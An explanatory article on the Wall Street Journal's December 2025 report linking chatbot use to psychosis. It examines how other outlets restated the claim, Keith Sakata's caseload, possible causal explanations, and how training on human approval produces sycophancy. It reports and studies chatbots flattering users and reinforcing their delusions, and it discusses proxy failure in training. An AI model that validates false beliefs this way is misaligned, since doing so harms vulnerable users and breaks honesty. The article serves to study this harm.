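# The Wall Street Journal report on psychiatrists treating chatbot-linked psychosis

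## What the Wall Street Journal reported

On 27 December 2025 The Wall Street Journal published *AI chatbots linked to psychosis, say doctors*, by Sam Schechner and Julie Jargon. A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that converses in ordinary language, and psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. They wrote that top psychiatrists increasingly agreed that using chatbots "might be linked to cases of psychosis". In the previous nine months these psychiatrists had "seen or reviewed the files of dozens of patients" who showed symptoms after long, delusion-filled conversations with a chatbot. The Indian newspaper Mint reprinted the article two days later, and by the end of the year outlets in Taiwan, Serbia, Argentina and elsewhere had reported on it.

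For their news article, Schechner and Jargon gathered the views of separate doctors and the results of separate research groups in the United States and Europe. Nobody had pooled the patients or analyzed them together, so "dozens" is a loose figure. Reviewing a patient's file means reading another person's notes rather than examining the patient, and two reviewers may have read the same file. The doctors also had no agreed definition for deciding which patients to count. Reporting of this kind can establish that specialists at several institutions have come to share a suspicion, but it cannot supply a rate or a comparison with people who never use chatbots.

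John Torous, who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, warned in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) against drawing too many conclusions from press accounts of such patients, which may lack medical context like a family history of schizophrenia. His warning applies less to the December article than to most, since psychiatrists usually know their patients' histories, although readers of the article can't check them.

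The Journal had been covering the subject since the summer. According to the newspaper's own account in the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin, a young man with autism, in July 2025. Irwin came to believe while talking with ChatGPT that he had made a major scientific breakthrough, and was then hospitalized with psychosis. In August, Schechner and a data reporter, Sam Kessler, published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations that had become publicly searchable online. The December article focused on doctors rather than users.

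The article drew on very different kinds of evidence. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had treated 12 hospitalized patients and three outpatients. Other UCSF psychiatrists had published a case report on a 26-year-old woman who believed that ChatGPT was putting her in touch with her dead brother. A Danish group under Søren Dinesen Østergaard, whose work PsyPost later summarized, had searched psychiatric patients' records for harm from chatbots. OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency in a given week. Several suicides and at least one killing had led to wrongful-death lawsuits. Adrian Preda, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Irvine, drew a comparison with monomania, an obsessive fixation on a single idea. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had already reported Sakata's dozen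 patients on 21 August, four months earlier.

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognize signs of distress, calm the conversation and guide people toward real-world help, and was working closely with mental-health clinicians. In that statement, she neither conceded nor disputed that ChatGPT had contributed to anyone's illness. The longer extract in Slashdot's *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* includes a podcast remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he could see how seeking companionship from a chatbot might go wrong, but that the company planned to leave adults room to decide for themselves.

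### Psychosis, delusion and a disputed label

Psychosis is a group of symptoms, not a single disease. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression can all cause it. Lack of sleep, some prescription medicines and the misuse of alcohol or drugs can also cause it, according to *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Psychiatrists look for three features. Delusions are false beliefs that other people do not widely share and that persist despite contrary evidence. Hallucinations are perceptions of things that are not there, such as voices. Disorganized thinking shows in speech that others cannot follow.

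One of these features is enough. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who specializes in early psychosis, explained in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that diagnosing a delusion depends largely on whether the belief is "fixed." Clinicians in his field rate unusual ideas from 0 to 6. A 1 or 2 is typical of ordinary people, a 3 to 5 means the idea is a problem but the person still doubts it a little, and only a 6, complete conviction, counts as a delusion. So half believing that ChatGPT is conscious does not by itself make someone psychotic. Conviction is hard to judge from outside, because a saved conversation shows what a person typed but may not show how firmly they believed it.

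Delusions dominated the chatbot cases. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, analyzed a set of reported cases with his team and found clear signs of delusional belief but no hallucinations or disordered thought, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. For that reason some specialists think the word "psychosis" claims too much. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at the same college, told WIRED that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better term, and the magazine put the objection in its headline: Robert Hart's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All* (2025). (Engineers also speak of chatbots "hallucinating", by which they mean producing false statements. As the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out, that has nothing to do with the clinical symptom.)

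The delusions varied less than one might expect, and nearly all of them made the believer a person of great importance. People believed that they had made a scientific breakthrough, as Irwin did, or had awakened a sentient machine, or were at the center of a conspiracy, or had a mission from God. The conversations that Schechner and Kessler had collected in August had similar themes of religious awakening, otherworldly origins and scientific discovery.

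Grandiose ideas are also common in mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood, with little sleep, which can include psychosis. This overlap makes the cases harder to interpret, because a manic person who is awake all night has many more hours to use a chatbot. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist and co-author of the report on the 26-year-old woman, described in UCSF (2026) a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania rather than its cause, and the same could be true of heavy chatbot use in some patients.

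The chatbot feature that worries psychiatrists most is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines it more narrowly as validating without reality-testing. The lack of reality-testing is the clinically important part. A friend who hears that someone has found a way to bend time will usually ask how or look doubtful, but a sycophantic chatbot skips that step.

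Chatbot-linked psychosis is psychosis that begins or worsens during heavy chatbot use. The term does not imply that the chatbot caused it. Neither this term nor "AI psychosis", the name most newspapers use, is a diagnosis. Torous and his colleagues call "AI psychosis" a media label, and Torous complained to the Harvard Gazette that it now gets attached whenever AI is involved. Sarma and his colleague Joseph Pierre prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because they do not know how the illness and the chatbot use are related. Patients receive established diagnoses, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so a hospital cannot count its chatbot-linked cases by looking up a diagnosis, and someone has to read the notes.

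### "Might be linked"

The central sentence of the Journal's article reports only that the psychiatrists agreed there "might" be a link between chatbots and psychosis. Two things are linked if they occur together more often than chance would explain. That could happen if chatbots brought on psychosis, but also if people developing psychosis turned to chatbots, or if something else, such as several sleepless nights, led to both.

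The psychiatrists declined to say outright that chatbots cause psychosis, though they expected long chatbot conversations to prove a risk factor. A risk factor makes an illness more likely across a group of people but doesn't establish why any one of them fell ill. Girgis's figures for schizophrenia illustrate the kind of evidence needed to identify one. The risk is about 1% in the general population and about 9% for the child of a parent with schizophrenia, though most such children never develop the illness. Schechner and Jargon had no comparable figures for chatbots and acknowledged that it was hard to quantify how many users were affected.

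"The technology might not introduce the delusion," Sakata told the Journal in a remark that many outlets repeated, but the user presents the delusion as reality and the chatbot accepts it and reflects it back, which makes the chatbot "complicit in cycling that delusion". His claim is only about what keeps a delusion going, not how it began. Pierre went a little further, asking why a person would "just happen to coincidentally enter a psychotic state" while using a chatbot. The question is fair when a patient's delusions and conversations track each other closely. But timing alone is weak evidence, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then and some of them would have become psychotic anyway.

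Some of the article's wording could lead a hurried reader to infer a stronger claim than the doctors had made. The headline uses "linked" without the "might". In Mint's version, a line below the headline describes people and their AI companions "entering into shared delusions", which implies that the software has beliefs. Schechner and Jargon also described Sakata's patients as having "AI-induced psychosis", a term that asserts a cause. They reported that other chatbot makers, including Character.AI, had acknowledged that their products contribute to mental-health issues, which is also a causal claim, although it covers much more than psychosis.

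The newspaper made a stronger claim about its stories as a whole in the account it gave to the Online Journalism Awards. It wrote that the longer users talked to the bots, the greater the possibility that the bots would steer them into delusion. A collection of striking cases cannot establish that longer use raises the risk, because doing so would also require information about people who talked for just as long and came to no harm.

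### How other outlets retold it

Retellings mostly made the claim stronger. The technology site Futurism published Landymore's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* before the end of the year. It replaced "might be" with "almost certainly", and a line beneath the headline read "a consensus is emerging". Landymore also reported that psychiatrists were wary of saying chatbots cause psychosis, and added that they were close to establishing the connection, but this came well down the page, where fewer people would read it.

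Landymore also changed the meaning of an OpenAI estimate. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania each week. Landymore wrote that around half a million users a week were having conversations that showed signs of "AI psychosis". That term implies that the chatbot is involved in the illness, but OpenAI's figure would include a person who had been psychotic for years before opening ChatGPT.

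Torous described a rather different consensus in April 2026. He said psychiatrists in his field generally agreed that they were not seeing people come to hospital saying that AI had caused their condition, and he felt comfortable calling it very rare for AI to set off psychosis. He thought it more common for a chatbot to amplify delusions that a patient already had, or to become the subject of the delusions. His account is compatible with what the Journal's doctors said but difficult to reconcile with Futurism's headline.

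Machine-written summaries stated the claim most strongly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news of harm from AI and attaches such summaries, with a notice that they do not represent its official views. The summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* states that medical professionals have reported dozens of cases in which chatbot use "contributed to" psychosis, delusions, suicides and a murder. A similar note below it covers a Balkan retelling of the Journal's report. The retelling's headline went no further than the Journal had, saying that psychiatrists increasingly connect psychosis with the use of AI, but the note states that the psychiatrists' observations and the reported cases "establish a causal link", which the Journal's doctors had declined to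 say.

Some headlines in the same OECD listing changed the claim more subtly. Infobae, in Argentina, wrote of a possible link, while the Chinese edition of The Epoch Times warned that getting hooked on AI chat may lead to psychosis, and the Serbian daily Dnevnik wrote that using AI may lead to mental disorders. "May lead to" sounds as cautious as "may be linked to", but it implies that the AI use comes first.

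On 29 December the technology forum Slashdot softened the Journal's headline from "Linked" to "May Be Linked", which matched the doubt in the reporters' opening sentence. The New York Times published a separate report, easily confused with the Journal's, on 26 January, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the Times about their experience with patients who use chatbots.

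Headlines can also be too reassuring. In the fall of 2026, UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* carried the line "Probably not, says a UCSF psychiatrist" just under its title. The psychiatrist, Sarma, made a more limited claim in the interview. He thought a chatbot was unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure". He left open that using a chatbot could worsen an episode or bring it on sooner in people who are already vulnerable.

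## Keith Sakata's patients and other doctors' caseloads

Keith Sakata first described his patients publicly on 11 August 2025, in a thread on X. He wrote that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI", Dupré reported that week in Futurism's *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*. He also explained psychosis as a failure of the brain to update its predictions. The Canadian radio program White Coat, Black Art called the thread "viral" in its listing for *The human face of 'AI psychosis'*, an episode with Sakata.

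Two days after posting, Sakata gave an interview, which TBPN Digest summarized in *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025). He stressed that the 12 were patients he had treated himself, not a count for the whole hospital system.

Sakata's count of 12 patients stayed the same across interviews, but the period it covered changed. TBPN Digest gives the past year. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* gives "so far this year", which in August meant less than eight months. A December article from the medical news site Medscape, which the blog Awesome Capital reposted as *AI Psychosis* (2025), gives "just a few months". Twelve patients in three months would be four times the rate of 12 in a year, so even Sakata's personal rate is uncertain.

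In December, Medscape and the Journal still gave Sakata's number as 12, though the Journal added three outpatients. Over the same months, ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users to more than 800 million. Perhaps no more patients of this kind came to Sakata, but he may also have kept quoting his August number or spent the fall away from the inpatient wards, since doctors in training rotate between wards and clinics. The unchanged count is weak evidence for or against the "wave" in Futurism's headline.

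### Who the patients were

Doctors had medically screened all 12 patients and admitted them to inpatient psychiatric care with severe psychotic symptoms, according to Slow Boring, which interviewed Sakata later in August for *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*. The Dallas Express' *Are chatbots quietly driving people into psychosis* describes them as mostly young adults with delusions, disorganized thinking and hallucinations. AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary* describes them as isolated young and middle-aged adults.

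The hallucinations set these patients apart from the cases that Hamilton Morrin's team analyzed in London, which involved little besides delusions. The difference may come from where the cases originated, since people who need to be hospitalized are likely to have a wider range of symptoms than people well enough to tell a reporter their story.

Most of the patients told Sakata about the chatbots themselves and showed him conversations on their phones, and one had a printout. In the other cases, relatives said that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before losing touch with reality. Sakata also drew on what roommates and outpatient clinicians told him. The saved conversations are good evidence because a doctor can read them instead of relying on the patient's memory. But his count would have missed patients who didn't mention a chatbot and whose families didn't know about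 it.

The conversations often ran to hundreds of messages. Sakata told Medscape that one began with quantum mechanics and "eventually morphed into something almost religious".

Sakata never presented the chatbot as his patients' only problem. Some had recently lost a job, some used alcohol or stimulants, and some had an underlying mood disorder. Stress, poor sleep and isolation were common in the days before they got worse. Slow Boring adds infection and pregnancy to the list. Sakata described his patients' factors only for the group, so readers cannot tell whether any of the 12 had none. Such a patient would be much stronger evidence against chatbots than someone who had been taking stimulants and not sleeping.

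Several patients seemed to deteriorate over a few days of sustained chatbot use. Medscape contrasted this with a Yale University study that found an average of about 22 months between the first changes and a full psychotic episode. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the Yale researchers measured the whole run-up to psychosis, including vague early changes, while Sakata was describing how fast symptoms intensified near the end. Mania and stimulant-induced psychosis can also develop within days, and Sakata had named both mood disorders and stimulants among his patients' problems.

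### Sakata's position and his view of the cause

News outlets usually called Sakata a psychiatrist or a "research psychiatrist". In 2025 he was a psychiatry resident at UCSF, and by December he was in his fourth year of training after medical school. Residents are qualified doctors who treat patients under supervision, so his rank is no reason to doubt that the 12 admissions happened.

He also worked with AI developers, advising on safety benchmarks and red-teaming language models, which means trying to provoke harmful answers so that developers can fix the problem. Medscape described him as working with technology companies, which it did not name, to evaluate and refine how their models behave in mental-health conversations. The article's disclosure statement listed no relevant financial relationships. TBPN Digest names one company he advised, the addiction-recovery startup Sunflower Sober.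 This work gave Sakata a professional stake in the subject and a better idea than most psychiatrists have of how a model behaves late in a long conversation.

Sakata's wording about cause varied. The phrase "because of AI", in the thread, sounds like a plain causal claim. But he also wrote there that linking AI to a break with reality is not the same as saying AI caused it, and he listed sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes as other contributors. AI was "the trigger", he wrote, "but not the gun". He told Slow Boring that "A.I. isn't causing psychosis", then compared chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but don't give it to every smoker.

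The comparison undercuts the denial, since cigarettes do cause lung cancer. Sakata's remarks seem to mean that a chatbot is not enough on its own to make someone psychotic, but can set off or worsen an episode in a person who is already vulnerable. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but Sakata had no comparison group, whereas epidemiologists established the danger of cigarettes by comparing large numbers of smokers with non-smokers. That August, Kevin Caridad, a psychotherapist who has consulted for companies developing AI for behavioral health, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "one or two or five cases" were too few to show a direct correlation, though he thought the subject needed close study.

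### The New York Times inquiry and a British survey

In a January 2026 New York Times report, more than 100 clinicians described overwhelmingly negative experiences with patients' chatbot use, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. One called a chatbot a patient's "meth". Some also saw benefits, such as patients practicing skills with a chatbot or using it as a nonjudgmental sounding board.

A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after sustained conversations with AI. Some came to believe that a person they were attracted to was sending them secret spiritual messages, and others that dead relatives were communicating through digital signals. Some of the seven had no history of mental illness. This is limited evidence against Sakata's account of people who "come in with vulnerabilities", because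 nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode, and vulnerabilities such as a family history may come to light only afterward.

A forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in the previous year. Two of them had delusional thinking that chatbot use had intensified before the crimes. Both had developed messianic beliefs, and in one case the chatbot had expanded on the person's psychotic ideas. Neither Sakata nor the Vanderbilt psychologist had given a total to compare their cases with.

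Two in 30 is about 7%, but with numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval for the share among similar defendants runs from just under 1% to about 22%. The figure also applies only to people whom a court or lawyer has sent for psychiatric evaluation after a violent crime. They are much more likely to be psychotic than the average patient, let alone the average chatbot user.

The Times collected its hundred accounts through reporting, not a survey. Clinicians with a disturbing case have more reason to answer a reporter than those without one, and Becker's Behavioral Health gives no figure for how many clinicians the newspaper approached. The accounts therefore cannot show what share of psychiatrists have seen such a patient.

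In October 2026, the British Psychological Society polled 197 psychologists, counselors and psychotherapists, according to *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026). Seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental-health support. The lack of clinical oversight worried 88%, and inaccurate information worried 87%. The poll recorded practitioners' opinions about a risk and did not count cases of psychosis. Most of these practitioners would also see few people as acutely ill as Sakata's patients, who needed hospital care.

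A more useful survey would take a random sample of psychiatrists and ask how many psychotic patients each had seen in the past year, and in how many of those cases a chatbot had played a part. It would also report how many psychiatrists did not reply. If only one in ten answered, the responses might come mostly from psychiatrists who were already worried.

### What a caseload can show

Sakata's 12 patients are enough to show that some people become severely psychotic while absorbed in conversations with a chatbot. Doctors examined them, so the evidence is firmer than most stories on social media. Researchers can also learn what to look for from details in a caseload, such as how long the patients' conversations were and what troubles they had beforehand.

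Doctors who know a patient well can notice harms that don't show up in any single chatbot reply. Karthik Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a colleague's patient who worries a lot about her health. She describes an ache to ChatGPT, which tells her it sounds normal and lists the symptoms that would justify calling a doctor. The answer is sensible, but she asks 20 times a day, and the repeated reassurance may be making her anxiety worse.

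Slow Boring calls recent, obsessive use of chatbots "the common thread" among Sakata's patients, but he grouped them together because of that use, so they were bound to share it. Job loss, isolation and drug use are more informative because he did not select for those, but they are common among psychiatric inpatients in general.

The patients' youth is also weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, because many people having a first episode would be using one even if chatbots were harmless. Medscape reports that psychosis most often begins at about 18 to 21, and cites data from the research organization RAND that 22% of Americans in that age group use chatbots for mental-health advice.

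### Frequency, trend and cause

To say how common chatbot-linked psychosis is, a doctor needs to know the total number of people among whom the cases arose. For Sakata, this could be all the psychotic patients he treated in the same period. That total is unknown, but the 12 were a relatively small fraction of his patients.

To see why the total matters, suppose a psychiatrist admits 200 people with psychosis a year, and 6% of people the patients' age spend hours a day talking to a chatbot. Even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis, about 12 of the 200 would be heavy users. If heavy use then doubled in the population, about 24 of the next year's 200 patients would be heavy users, and the psychiatrist could honestly report that cases had doubled.

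Coincidence is a less convincing explanation, as Pierre implied in his question to the Journal, when a delusion developed message by message from a conversation about physics. But people with psychosis have long incorporated the technology around them into their delusions, and some believed that radio or television was sending them secret messages. A delusion about a chatbot, or one worked out with its help, might have formed around something else in another decade.

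The Dallas Express says that doctors are treating "an increasing number of patients", many with no history of mental illness, and gives Sakata's 12 as an example, though most of them had other vulnerabilities. A single count of 12 cannot show an increase, which would take at least two counts made in the same way at different times. Chatbot use among patients is also growing. In the British poll, practitioners reported a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support, although this depends on their knowing who had been using it a year earlier. Growth on that scale would produce more psychotic patients who use chatbots even if the risk of psychosis stayed the same.

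Publicity can also raise the number of recorded cases. Psychiatrists who have read about chatbot-linked psychosis start asking about it, and they find patients whom they would previously have recorded simply as delusional. Sakata urged his colleagues to ask about AI use the way they ask about alcohol or sleep. If they do, recorded cases will rise even if no more people are falling ill. Earlier counts were probably too low because fewer psychiatrists asked, so this bias exaggerates the growth in cases but not necessarily the total.

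Families who have seen a doctor on the news may also seek that doctor out. This cannot explain Sakata's original 12 patients, whom he treated before his thread made him known, though stories about other people's delusions were already circulating that summer. It could affect the outpatient caseload of any psychiatrist who has since become known for such cases. Location probably matters too, because UCSF is in San Francisco, close to many chatbot companies, and its patients may have started using chatbots earlier than patients elsewhere.

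### Counting the same patient twice

The caseloads can't meaningfully be added together because Sakata counted hospital admissions, the Vanderbilt psychologist counted patients whose delusions had escalated, and the forensic psychiatrist counted criminal defendants.

The same patient can also appear in several reports. One psychiatrist in the Times inquiry had documented the case of a healthcare professional who was restless and taking medication for ADHD. After two nights of chatbot use, she became convinced that her dead brother was communicating with her through digital footprints. She appears to be the 26-year-old woman in the UCSF case report, whom the Journal had described a month earlier, so a reader of both newspapers could easily have taken her for two people.

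She may also be one of Sakata's 12, since he worked at the same institution as the psychiatrists who wrote up her case. One of those psychiatrists, Joseph Pierre, has seen a handful of cases, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. In a teaching hospital, a resident, a supervising psychiatrist and a consultant may all treat the same person, and each could truthfully count that person as their own case.

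A hospital can avoid much of this double counting by searching its own records, where each patient should appear only once. Clinicians at Vanderbilt did this after noticing more new patients with AI-related delusions. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental-health care there and found that such cases were rare overall, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The psychologist's seven patients may well be among those cases.

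## Explanations of the link between chatbot use and psychosis

Hospital records can show how many patients with psychosis had been using a chatbot, but not why. There are four possible explanations. The chatbot may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It may worsen an existing episode, or hasten one that would have happened anyway. Heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of psychosis. Or chatbot use and psychosis may coincide only because so many people now use chatbots.

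More than one explanation can apply to the same patient. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) consider it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, and that this use then makes their illness worse.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Earlier risk factors | After the person stops | Population rates |
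|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Heavy use starts before any sign of illness | Some patients have none | Symptoms ease, though an episode can outlast its trigger | More people become psychotic as heavy use spreads |
| Worsening or hastening | Early signs come first, and decline speeds up with heavy use | Most patients have some | Symptoms ease partly, but the underlying illness remains | Episodes become more severe or start at younger ages, with little change in how many people ever fall ill |
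| Early symptom | Use climbs alongside sleeplessness and other early signs | Same as in other psychotic patients | Little change; use falls as the person recovers | No change, but patients use chatbots more than similar people do |
| Coincidence | No consistent order | Same as in other psychotic patients | No change | No change, and patients use chatbots about as much as similar people do |

Chat logs show when someone used a chatbot, but the start of psychosis is much harder to date, so it is difficult to establish which came first. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, anxiety, depression and irritability set in two to four weeks before delusions or hallucinations in most cases. Loneliness and negative emotions also make people more likely to start talking to a chatbot. Someone who turned to ChatGPT three weeks before becoming delusional may therefore have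 been ill already.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that people in a first episode of psychosis also often type questions related to their delusions into search engines. A chatbot can now take the search engine's place. This supports Karthik Sarma's suggestion that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom.

Even if a patient had no known risk factors, it would be unclear whether a chatbot triggered the psychosis or only hastened it. Under the stress-vulnerability model of psychosis, people differ in how much strain they can take before becoming ill, and many never learn their limit. The answer then depends on whether some other strain would have caused an episode later, which nobody can observe. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) describes chatbots as "contextual modifiers" that may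 shape the onset or structure of psychosis alongside a person's existing vulnerabilities, which leaves the question open.

Recovery is weak evidence too. Patients often stop using the chatbot when they enter hospital, where they also sleep, take antipsychotic medicine and lose access to stimulants, so they would probably improve whichever of the four explanations was correct. A relapse soon after returning to the chatbot would be more informative if nothing else had changed.

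Population rates can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Suppose a country has 25,000 first episodes of psychosis a year and chatbots trigger another 250. The total rises by 1%, which a minor change in how doctors record diagnoses could hide. Comparing patients with similar people who are well would be more sensitive. If the patients had used chatbots no more than the others, coincidence would be the most likely explanation. If the patients had used chatbots much more, researchers would still have to work out whether the chatbot use or the illness came first.

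### The feedback loop

Most accounts of how a chatbot could trigger or worsen psychosis describe a loop. It usually begins with ordinary use, such as help with work or school. Useful answers lead the person to trust the chatbot and move on to personal or philosophical questions. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man who used ChatGPT for his son's assignment and within three weeks was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula.

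The user offers an unusual idea, perhaps only as a possibility. A sycophantic chatbot affirms it and adds reasons, technical terms and connections that the user had not thought of. Some of these may be false, since chatbots can produce fluent statements with no basis in fact.

A language model generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so once that text treats the idea as true, the next reply is more likely to do the same. Memory features can carry the idea into later conversations. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) compares this gradual drift to a "jailbreak", in which someone gets a forbidden answer from a model through a series of individually harmless steps.

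The user comes back more certain and with a more developed version of the idea. Friends and relatives who doubt it become less pleasant company than the chatbot, so the user spends less time with the people most likely to suggest an ordinary explanation. The process repeats, with each conversation starting from a stronger belief.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023, before there were any verified cases, that chatbots could set off delusions in people prone to them. He thought the cause might be the mental conflict of talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of his invented examples, a person who believes that he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet. By the time of Østergaard's second editorial, *Generative Artificial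 Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), users and their relatives had written to him with similar stories, and he put more weight on sycophancy and less on the mental conflict.

Østergaard made a stronger causal claim than most of his colleagues. "Personally, I'm quite certain that there is a causal relationship," he said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, though he called his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it. He asked for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use a chatbot. He has also proposed a separate mechanism for mania, in which the chatbot matches a person's elated mood, keeps up with their racing thoughts and is available all night.

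Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues in London used cases from the press to describe a gradual slide from practical use to fixed belief, which they call "epistemic drift". In his August 2025 thread, Keith Sakata described psychosis as a failure of the brain to update its predictions after checking them against reality. A chatbot that agrees with everything makes the check useless, because false predictions seem to pass it. Adrian Preda compared chatbot-linked psychosis to monomania, in which a person's interests narrow to one theme. A chatbot will discuss that theme for as long as the user likes.

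*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the chatbot and the user affect each other. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The paper argues that neither the chatbot's failings nor the user's are enough to explain the harm. For example, people with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, so each affirming reply may influence them more than it would other people.

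To test the idea, they had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. In 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had told both copies which personality to adopt, and no human took part, so the result shows how that model responds to paranoid text rather than how people form delusions. The comparison with *folie à deux* is also imperfect because, as Dohnány and colleagues note, chatbots reverse their position too readily when challenged. A user who begins to doubt a belief can therefore often get the chatbot to drop it.

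Olisaeloka and colleagues combined the user's vulnerability, the pattern of use and the design of the chatbot into one cycle, which they described as "probabilistic rather than deterministic". Most people who have long conversations with a chatbot would never complete the cycle.

Chatbots might also contribute to psychosis without affirming false beliefs. Someone who talks to one late into the night loses sleep and sees fewer people, and both raise the risk of psychosis in a vulnerable person. If these effects matter most, getting people to log off at night would help more than making chatbots less agreeable.

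### How training on approval produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Developers then adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's replies, and the training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The ratings stand in for the developers' actual goal, which is replies that are accurate and good for the user.

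People like to hear that they are right. If raters give slightly higher marks to replies that agree with them, the model will learn to agree, even if no one intended it to. Dohnány and colleagues call this "proxy failure", meaning that the system improves on a measure while getting worse at what the measure was supposed to represent. They also cite a study in which training chatbots to sound more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' mistaken beliefs.

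GPT-4o, for many months the standard model in ChatGPT, became the best-known example of sycophancy. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model so flattering that users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The update had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Human ratings had also shaped the earlier version that OpenAI restored.

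Dolan reports that monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, coinciding with the update and a surge in news coverage. The news coverage is the more likely reason for the rise, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the update by May. Page views also measure interest rather than illness, so they don't show that the update caused the wave of cases that followed.

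Sycophancy is well documented. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research finding that leading models validated users 50% more than other people did, even in potentially harmful situations. This makes the second step of the loop plausible, but not every user who gets such replies becomes more convinced.

### A model of growing conviction

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone can make a reasonable person certain of something false. Their hypothetical user is an ideal Bayesian, who adjusts a belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The user trusts the chatbot to report facts impartially and starts out 50% confident in a false claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous.

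Each fact is a weak clue. A fact that supports the claim would turn up three-fifths of the time if the claim were true and two-fifths of the time if it were false. Each supporting reply therefore multiplies the user's odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and each opposing reply divides them by 1.5. If supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by *n*, the user's confidence is

1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ).

A lead of one reply gives 60% confidence, a lead of five gives 88%, and a lead of 12 gives just over 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

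An impartial chatbot would rarely lead a user to near-certainty in the false claim. Three-fifths of the facts point against the claim, so the chance that supporting replies ever outnumber opposing ones by 12, the lead needed for near-certainty, is (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user has just said. The user's chance of voicing the false claim in each round equals their confidence in it, so each step toward the claim makes another more likely. In simulations of 100 rounds, a chatbot that always flattered and could invent facts led half of the users to near-certainty in the false claim. Even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic, users reached that point more often than with an impartial chatbot.

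Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the model, the chatbot has two facts to choose from in each round. Each has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. When the user voices the claim, the chatbot can therefore support it 64% of the time without saying anything untrue.

Warning users about sycophancy also helped, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the flattery became obvious and users learned to discount it.

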